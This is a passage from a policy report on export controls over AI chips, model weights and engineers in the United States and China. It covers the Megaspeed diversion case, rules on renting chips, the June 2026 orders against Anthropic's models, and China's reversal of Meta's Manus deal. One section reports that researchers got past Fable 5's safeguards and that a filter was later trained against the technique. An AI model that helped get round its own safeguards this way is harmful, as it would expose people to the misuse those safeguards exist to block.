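| Site | American company receives the chips | Other company receives the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No licence, but regular reports | Licence |
| UAE or Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |

The exclusion does not apply to the rule on renting, so an American cloud company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in London to a Chinese developer. But the rule covers only chips that have left the United States, so the same developer could apparently still rent H100s in Virginia without one.

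### Megaspeed and the diversion of chips

Washington acted when it did mainly because of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. US officials suspect it of helping Chinese companies by renting them computing, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, and by letting the chips themselves go to China. Before November 2026, renting was generally lawful, but exporting the chips without a licence was not.

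The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but said little in public until November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives their account. In 2025 Nvidia asked for sales records and put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, whose relationship with Nvidia's chief executive later led to his brief resignation. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Huang, barred her from returning and are continuing their inquiries. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

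The first charges to name Megaspeed came on 8 December 2026. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan indicted Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company that they link to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They say he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipment of those servers to China. They allege that he worked with Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the American server maker Super Micro, and with a former sales manager there. The prosecutors value the diverted servers at more than $2.5 billion and quote messages between Shao and Liaw.

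If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, that money would buy 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips. These prices are a rough guess, but even 40,000 chips would be more than fifty times the new threshold for renting.

None of this has been proved at trial. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Shao is a fugitive, though a former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, while Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it cut Megaspeed off in February 2025. The week before the indictment, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

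Other cases suggest that the problem is wider. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that Chinese universities on a US trade blacklist had obtained the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, and Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips.

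The Megaspeed investigation took about two years to lead to an indictment, even with sales records, an inspection and the cooperation of a friendly government. The seller's own checks were also weak if, as prosecutors allege, one of its founders was helping the buyer. An inspection can confirm that the right number of chips is in the building that day, but not who has rented them or whether they will stay there. Chips that could report their own location would help show whether they had been moved, but not who had rented them.

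A data-centre operator in South-East Asia that hides its owners or customers from Nvidia and the US government would probably also hide them from a developer that rents space from it.

### What chip licences do against espionage

Chip licences were designed to keep computing power away from China, and they only partly protect American developers' secrets. The clearest benefit is that fewer Chinese companies will share buildings with American developers, because the new rule makes it harder for large Chinese companies to move in.

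The protection has gaps. Chinese companies can still rent up to 758 H100s at a site without a licence, and a hostile tenant needs only one machine to start looking for a flaw in the software that separates customers. The exemption for recommender systems could let a Chinese video company rent thousands more nearby. A developer that wants no Chinese tenants on its site has to exclude them in its contract with the operator.

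Where the US government requires a licence, as it does for Abu Dhabi, it can also insist on guards, staff checks and logs. An American company that builds its own site in Malaysia needs no licence for the chips and files reports instead, so BIS has no obvious occasion to set security conditions there, and the same is true in Britain. This exemption is reasonable if the worry is smuggling, because a big American company is unlikely to ship its own chips to China. It is harder to justify if the worry is spying, because American companies' sites would hold the most valuable weights, and an intelligence service could recruit a technician in Johor, Malaysia, as easily as anywhere else.

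Chip licences cannot prevent the theft itself. Google's Linwei Ding took documents from inside the United States, and no export rule on hardware would have affected him. Nor can they stop a thief from using what was stolen. Kimi K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5 chips

Three servers of eight chips each could run a copy, with some memory to spare for the work itself. A stolen frontier model ten times larger would need about 30 servers, which a smuggler could still supply. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run and make it hard to train a better successor.

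The shortage also makes it more tempting to steal methods that need fewer chips, so tighter chip controls should come with better protection for research. The controls can still be justified, since a rival with plenty of chips could use stolen methods on a larger scale.

Licences are more useful against a host state that wants control. A host that expects more chips each year has a reason to keep its promises. That reason weakens as the site fills up, and disappears if the host can buy equally good chips elsewhere.

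### Industry's objections

Nvidia and the cloud companies objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers and hurt American sales without making anyone safer. As with the Gulf agreements, this argument was weak for large projects in 2025 but becomes stronger as Chinese production grows. It hardly applies to the new rule on renting, which mainly excludes Chinese companies, because their government already encourages them to buy Chinese chips.

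Allied governments complained instead that the tiers insulted them. Poland and Israel were in the same group as countries with much closer ties to China. The reply was that a chip in a friendly country can still be resold, but the rule offered little evidence that Poland was reselling any. The November rule is easier to defend because it names five countries and gives diversion as the reason, but a smuggler can set up in a sixth. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, though always after the chips have begun to flow. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

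Operators also say that they cannot always tell who their customers are. A customer may be a shell company in Dubai with a parent in the Cayman Islands and an owner in Shenzhen. In response, BIS requires thorough checks on direct and indirect ownership. Banks already have to do something similar, and an order for a thousand scarce chips is large enough to justify a few weeks of checking. But a small operator without a compliance department may do the checks badly, and a determined buyer will have convincing documents.

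The fairest complaint is about how BIS treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies that the rule affects, call some of BIS's statements about earlier data centres with Chinese users significant but contestable. For 17 years companies could rely on BIS's advice that renting out computing was not an export. The government can reasonably withdraw that advice, but it would be unfair to punish operators for having relied on it, unless they also concealed who owned the chips.

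The firm also warns that operators with many sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It suggests that they challenge the threshold and the test for linked sites during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. Separation costs a cloud company money, because idle chips in one group cannot serve the other. It would benefit an American developer renting from the same company, because a Chinese tenant could no longer share the developer's machines. If BIS raises the threshold, more operators could keep serving Chinese and other customers from the same machines.

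## Export controls on models and know-how

A developer with its chips in Abu Dhabi still has to copy a model's weights to them. Its engineers there will learn some of its methods, and foreign customers will send the model questions. US export law treats each of these differently, but by late 2026 none normally needed a licence.

### What counts as an export

BIS can control goods, software and technology. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so it can include an explanation at a whiteboard as well as a file. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which gives each item's classification number and the countries to which exporting it requires a licence. Exporters usually do not need a licence for unlisted items, unless the items are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer, or are for a forbidden military use.

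Model weights fit the export control system well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". Copying them to a server abroad is an export even if the developer owns the server, because the weights have left the country.

Know-how can count as exported even if it never leaves the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. It treats the export as going to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

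The deemed-export rule applies only if the foreign colleague learns something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS wrote in 2016 that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access alone does not either. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

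The control list includes technology for designing advanced chips, but it has no entry aimed at methods of training language models. An American developer can therefore usually teach a foreign colleague its best unpublished training method without asking BIS for permission, whether the colleague is in London or San Francisco. Trade-secret law punishes people who steal such a method but does not stop the owner from sharing it.

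Published work is entirely exempt from export controls. A developer needs no licence to describe a new method in a paper or to post a model's weights online for anyone to download, even though Chinese laboratories will read the paper and run the model. A Harvard Law Review essay connects this exemption to the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Oddly, a control on weights can stop a developer from putting one copy in a locked room in Abu Dhabi while leaving it free to publish the same weights to the whole world.

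Using a model over a network is the hardest case. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS's earlier opinions that renting out computing was not an export also covered remote use of cloud software, and they were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The vote suggests that the House did not think BIS already had that power.

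Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be exports under existing law. An answer containing information needed to build a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools, might itself count as technology. That would justify controls on particular answers, which is much narrower than a control on all foreign use.

### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set the chip caps, introduced the first control on weights. BIS created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That much computation would take 100,000 H100s about a month, and is roughly thirty times what was used to train DeepSeek's V3.

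BIS gave two main reasons. The first was that the weights are valuable, because a rival can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture and code more easily than it can train new weights. The second was that sending advanced models to any foreign country increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls of its own.

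The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send these weights to anyone in any country, but it made a broad exception for companies from the United States and the 18 allies in the top tier. Such a company could send weights to any country outside Macau and the arms-embargoed group if it stored them in a building that met three of the bureau's security guidelines for approved data centres, even if the building as a whole was not approved. OpenAI could have put a model in G42's campus on those terms, but G42, as an Emirati company, would have needed a licence to receive the same weights.

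The control also covered models trained outside the United States. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a model, BIS treated the weights as subject to US law, just as it treats chips from a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools. An Emirati company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to India. The rule also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions, so making small changes first would not have avoided the requirement.

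This would have given Washington some say over what a foreign operator did with its chips after delivery. Chip licences give it little control over this. The rule would have been difficult to enforce, because model weights can be sent abroad in a few hours over an ordinary internet connection, without going through customs as servers do. BIS relied partly on cloud companies to notice possible exports. It warned them that training a large model for a customer from outside the allied group was a red flag, and that they should ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

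No developer had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration had shelved it by the compliance date. BIS formally deleted 4E091 in its November 2026 rule on renting chips. Morrison Foerster points out that the same rule kept BIS's worldwide authority over foreign-made advanced chips. A chip made in Taiwan is therefore still under US authority, but 4E091 no longer extends that authority to weights trained on it.

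BIS can still use its general powers to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS can give a new item a temporary classification, 0Y521, while it works out a permanent rule. Mayer Brown suggests using this classification to set a common threshold for AI models.

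BIS can use some of these powers against a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June 2026 orders on Anthropic's models

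On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

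Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat.

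A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

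Lutnick relied on the interim power over emerging technologies and the rule on military intelligence. He wrote that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

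The two sides disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

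They also disagreed about how dangerous the workaround was. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. The Amazon report included one example of code for exploiting a flaw, and Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same thing, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

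The public evidence on the danger mostly favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company or from people it showed the report to. One of them, the security specialist Katie Moussouris, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published an evaluation that would show it.

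Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

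On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

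The company had also trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more requests that are harmless, including some routine coding, and passes them to an older model.

### Speed, breadth and legal footing

The government issued a formal order about a day after Amazon's call, and Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours later. By contrast, the Megaspeed investigation took about two years to produce an indictment. An American developer that still controls every copy of its model can obey an order very quickly. If a foreign partner had held Fable 5's weights and run its own service, the same letter from Lutnick to Anthropic would not have shut that service down.

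The other reason for the speed was the lack of interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through one and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. Kessler said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

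Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether the law allowed this. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they pointed out that the statute on emerging technologies calls for interagency and public notice procedures before the government identifies a technology for control. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

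The order was far broader than the danger Lutnick described. He feared military intelligence services in a few countries, which Anthropic was already trying to keep out, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons and in practice took the models away from Americans. An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the approach as cautious, because the government can stop a possible leak first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a fair defence of a short suspension if the danger is serious, but it is harder to apply to the two and a half weeks in which most American users had neither model.

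After losing overnight a tool that their defenders used, foreign governments that depend on American models may ask for copies of the weights on their own soil, run by their own operators, so that Washington cannot cut off access. If developers agree, the United States will have less control over those models than it had before the order.

The legal basis was weakest for foreign customers, where it mattered most. Commerce had to treat answering a customer's question as a release of the model's technology, although the customer never sees that technology. Its best argument is that enough answers can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model through distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also extract source code from object code with enough effort, yet the rules do not count handing over object code as a deemed export.

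The military-intelligence rule was also a poor fit. It applies to listed countries, and Mayer Brown know of no earlier case in which the government used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for widely available software. That argument depends on whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights or access to the model. Anthropic had never published the weights, but access was already public because the company offered it to anyone who signed up.

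Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a court to block. When BIS restricted the renting of chips in November, it required a licence to send the chips abroad and did not claim that logging in was itself an export. Its claim that it can control access to models is therefore still largely untested.

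The order may influence developers even if a court would have struck it down, because a company with a new model to sell can rarely wait months for a ruling. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in Congress that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer stays out of the voluntary scheme. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, although no such letter to the company is publicly known.

### A standing control or individual orders

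The table compares 4E091, if the government had enforced it, with an individual order like the one in June.

| What happens | 4E091 | Order like June's |
|---|---|---|
| Developer copies large closed weights to its own site in Malaysia | Allowed if the site meets the security conditions | Licence, but only after officials have issued an order |
| Developer gives those weights to an Emirati company | Licence | Licence, but only after an order |
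| Foreign customer asks the model questions | Not covered | Licence, if Commerce's reading of the law is right |
| Engineer explains a training method to a foreign colleague | Not covered | Not covered unless the order names the method |
| Developer publishes the weights | Exempt | Exempt once published |
| Spy copies the weights | No protection beyond the security conditions | No protection |

A standing control works better than an individual order for decisions about where to build, because a developer can read the conditions before it signs a lease and put the cost of meeting them into the contract. An individual order suits an emergency, such as the discovery that a released model has an unexpected capability, but it comes too late to influence a data centre's design.

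The hard part of a standing control is deciding which models it covers. The number of training operations is easy to define and the developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need a quarter as many by January 2027:

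10²⁶ ÷ 2² = 2.5 × 10²⁵

A smaller model that matched a controlled one would be just as dangerous but would fall below the threshold. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed to train such a model. Export controls would, meanwhile, still cover a large model with mediocre results. BIS made the threshold adjustable, but the agency could lower it only after noticing that smaller models had caught up, and a lower threshold would cover many more harmless models.

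Officials could test a model's abilities directly. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Such testing comes closer to the real worry, but nobody has published a definition of that level, and the result depends on the tests. If the exploit in the Amazon report had been the test, every model Anthropic tried would have failed it. A developer also cannot know the result until it has trained the model, and by then the weights may already be in a foreign data centre.

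Open models catch up with closed ones after about three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. After that, requiring an export licence for the closed model's weights protects very little. A standing control should therefore cover unreleased and recent models, and drop each one once an open model has matched it.

A control on weights affects fewer foreign staff than a control on any use of a model, if developers already limit who can reach the weights. A company with 3,000 engineers might let 50 handle the weights, and would need licences only for the foreigners among those 50. A control on any use would affect every foreigner in the company. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. An exemption for a developer's own vetted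 employees, like the one Lutnick added on 26 June, would avoid much of this, though employees are also the people best placed to steal from the developer.

The burden on customers comes almost entirely from controls on access. A bank that has built a model into its software would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor whose work passes through the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to also look for indirect connections, such as a sales tool or an automated agent that sends requests to the model without an employee noticing. Controls on weights would not require these checks, because customers never receive the weights.

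Neither approach constrains thieves, because they will not apply for a licence. An export control can give prosecutors an extra charge, but they can already bring one under trade-secret law, and both charges are useful only if they can arrest the thief. Requiring a developer to have security in place before it sends the weights abroad reduces the chance of theft. 4E091 included such requirements, but the June order did not cover how Anthropic should store its models.

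The gap is widest at sites that American companies run themselves. In Malaysia, for example, they need no licence for their chips or for copying their newest weights there. BIS could restore the storage conditions for unreleased and recent models without reviving the rest of 4E091 or the chip caps. A separate law should govern foreign customers' access to models, with published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein has called for Congress to set up such a framework. Days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

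## How China restricts its own AI firms abroad

American export law barely limits what engineers can teach colleagues abroad. The Chinese government worries more about losing expertise this way, and in 2026 it began deciding whether some AI engineers could leave the country. It also made Meta give up a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

### Manus moves to Singapore

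Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its founder, Xiao Hong, had been building software companies in China since about 2015. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's account of the case, says that engineers at his Beijing company, founded in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus. The company released Manus in March 2025, and the American venture firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment in it.

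In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore and laid off others, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition*, by three Beijing lawyers, Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), describes how the core business at first stayed with the Beijing company. The group then moved its key people and technology abroad step by step, until the Chinese companies had only minor businesses left.

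Enough Chinese companies have moved abroad that the practice has a nickname, "Singapore-washing". They move for looser rules, foreign customers or foreign capital. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said in VermögensZentrum's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* that Beijing had "tolerated" the practice for a while.

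By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and subscriptions worth more than $100 million a year. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The press reported a price of $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The sale closed that month and Meta began to absorb the business, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny.

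### How Beijing undid the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned the two men, who were based in Singapore, about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country. Meta said the sale complied fully with the law, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

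It is unclear how formal this restriction was. The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance rather than an exit ban, and the Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Even if it was only guidance, a founder whom officials have advised to stay in China would be unwise to try to leave.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the announcement as a one-line statement. The NDRC gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision.

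Since an American company had bought a Singaporean one, China needed a legal connection to the sale, and Chambers suggests how officials may have found one. China's investment law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country, and its review rules apply when a foreigner gains actual control of a business in key technologies. Officials could therefore treat the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one transaction that gave a foreigner control of a business built in China. The decision's wording fits this reading, because it refers to the "Manus project" rather than any company's shares. Peng and colleagues defend the same approach as putting substance before form. Neither the law nor the decision makes clear how much of a company's early work must have taken place in China before the rule applies.

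Before a prohibition, companies can normally consult the reviewers, answer their questions, change the deal or accept conditions. There is no public record of whether Meta or Manus did so. Because Meta had already closed the deal, it could no longer abandon it.

Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August a group of former investors, not including Benchmark, bought Manus for $2 billion. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reports that by 2 September Manus was operating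 independently again under its founders.

Beijing therefore got the ownership it wanted in about seven and a half months, but the knowledge was harder to recover. Although Manus told its users it would delete some data created since the sale, Meta's engineers had spent more than five months with the product and its builders, and no order can make them forget what they learned. AMD's Chinese partners likewise kept their know-how after Washington cut off the joint ventures in 2019.

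### What the published rules cover

China has no published export control on AI models as a whole. It does have a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue's entry on information processing covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but only those designed specifically for Chinese or for China's minority languages. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, Chinese officials also added software that recommends content to individual users.

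The Commerce Ministry never publicly found that this catalogue applied to Manus. The catalogue would have been awkward to apply, because Manus ran on other companies' models and its own contribution was the engineering around them.

China's data rules apply when a company sends personal information or what the law calls "important data" abroad. They also impose duties on a buyer that receives important data in a merger. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). US agencies accuse both companies of copying Claude through disguised queries. If those queries contained Chinese users' words, the companies were also sending Chinese data to an American developer, and both governments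 would have grounds to object.

Order 837, a State Council regulation, has governed Chinese investment abroad since 1 July. It provides for security reviews and covers sending staff to work abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training overseas, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). A company that moved its engineers before its assets, as many start-ups would, could therefore come under review early. But The Jerusalem Post reported that the rules did not specify which deals or transfers the government would forbid.

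Another regulation, Order 841, has applied to individuals since 15 September. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the Commerce Ministry and other departments may bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for violating export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed term, while bans for other offences in the same article last six months to three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security. That exception could cover most cases involving advanced AI.

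Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about when the new power allows exit bans. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the person must have broken a rule, and that their job or employer is not enough. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security body, treats the article as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without an export violation. The text on technology supports Song and Guan. However, an older exit law already allows bans on security grounds, so the narrower reading may give an engineer little protection.

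China's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

### Reported limits on travel

Most of the travel limits on AI staff are known from anonymous sources, mainly through Bloomberg, and do not come from any published rule. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans, though they did not always need permission.

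By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. State-owned companies had long held their senior executives' passports, but it was unusual for the government to restrict travel at private ones. Researchers at several private companies were also handing their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

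In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). The report did not describe a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's relatives. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

These accounts are consistent, but several repeat the same Bloomberg reporting and so do not independently confirm it. Nobody has published the number of people affected or the share of travel requests that officials refuse. Without the refusal rate, it is unclear whether the system is a nuisance or close to confinement.

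Song and Guan point out that Order 841 does not create this approval system. An engineer who has broken no rule may therefore have no written decision to challenge. Because the pressure is informal, officials can also change who is on the list without announcing it, and a ministry can say it knows nothing about a particular case.

### Beijing's reasons and its objections

The Manus decision included no reasons, so the fullest explanations come from commentators in state media. Zhu (2026), a policy researcher at Zhejiang University, wrote for the state broadcaster CGTN that agents are a national priority because they log in to accounts, run code and handle large amounts of personal and company data. Zhu was concerned that start-ups developed technology in China with Chinese engineers, reorganised offshore and then sold out to American companies. Yuyuan Tantian, another state-media outlet,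 insisted in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that AI companies could still expand abroad.

Zhu also wrote that "talent mobility remains permissible". By then the two Manus founders had been told to stay in China, and Bloomberg's report on travel approvals appeared less than four weeks later.

China objects to American controls partly because they reach into other countries. In June 2025 the United States was pressing foreign governments not to use Huawei's AI chips. People's Daily (2025), the Communist Party's newspaper, called this "economic bullying and protectionism" and said it undercut other nations' right to choose their own path in AI. It also said export controls would not hold China back. The complaint about third countries is harder to defend since Beijing reversed the sale of a Singaporean company.

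Zhu replies that the United States does the same. It restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and it forced ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of TikTok's American business. The comparison is fair up to a point, since both governments looked beyond where a company was registered. But Washington had a stronger connection to TikTok, which had absorbed an American company and had about 170 million American users. Congress also published its reasons, and ByteDance could argue its case up to the Supreme Court, where it lost. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent of the new American venture.

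The US government does not always publish its evidence either, and did not when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. However, a customer could sue over that order, an option nobody has with the Manus decision in China.

### How the two countries' controls compare

| Object | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for exports and for some foreign data centres with Chinese customers | Few top chips to withhold; may bar foreign companies' staff from leaving if they help enforce sanctions on China |
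| Models | No standing control on weights; individual orders possible | Licences for some language and recommendation technology; no general control on weights |
| People | Limits on sharing controlled technology with foreign staff; no general travel approval for AI engineers | Exit bans for people who break technology trade rules; unpublished travel approvals for selected staff and some relatives |
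| Ownership | CFIUS reviews foreign buyers; the Treasury restricts investment in Chinese AI | Security review of foreign buyers, even after a company has moved; separate review of investment abroad |

The US and Chinese governments each focus their restrictions on what they believe the other lacks. The US restricts chips because its companies design the best ones. China cannot do the same, but it has leverage over many of the engineers behind Chinese AI, who are its citizens and live within its borders.

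Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download, but Chinese officials stop engineers at comparable companies from travelling on holiday without permission. The travel limits protect algorithmic insights, which American export controls on AI mostly don't cover. An engineer who moves to California can use those insights to help a rival design its next model, whereas published weights give away only one finished model.

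China's travel limits on AI engineers only partly protect against leaks. An engineer who cannot board a plane can still send a file, talk to a foreign colleague online or meet a recruiter in Beijing. The limits work best against engineers taking jobs abroad, since a new employer would get years of the person's judgement, not just one document.

### The cost of keeping people at home

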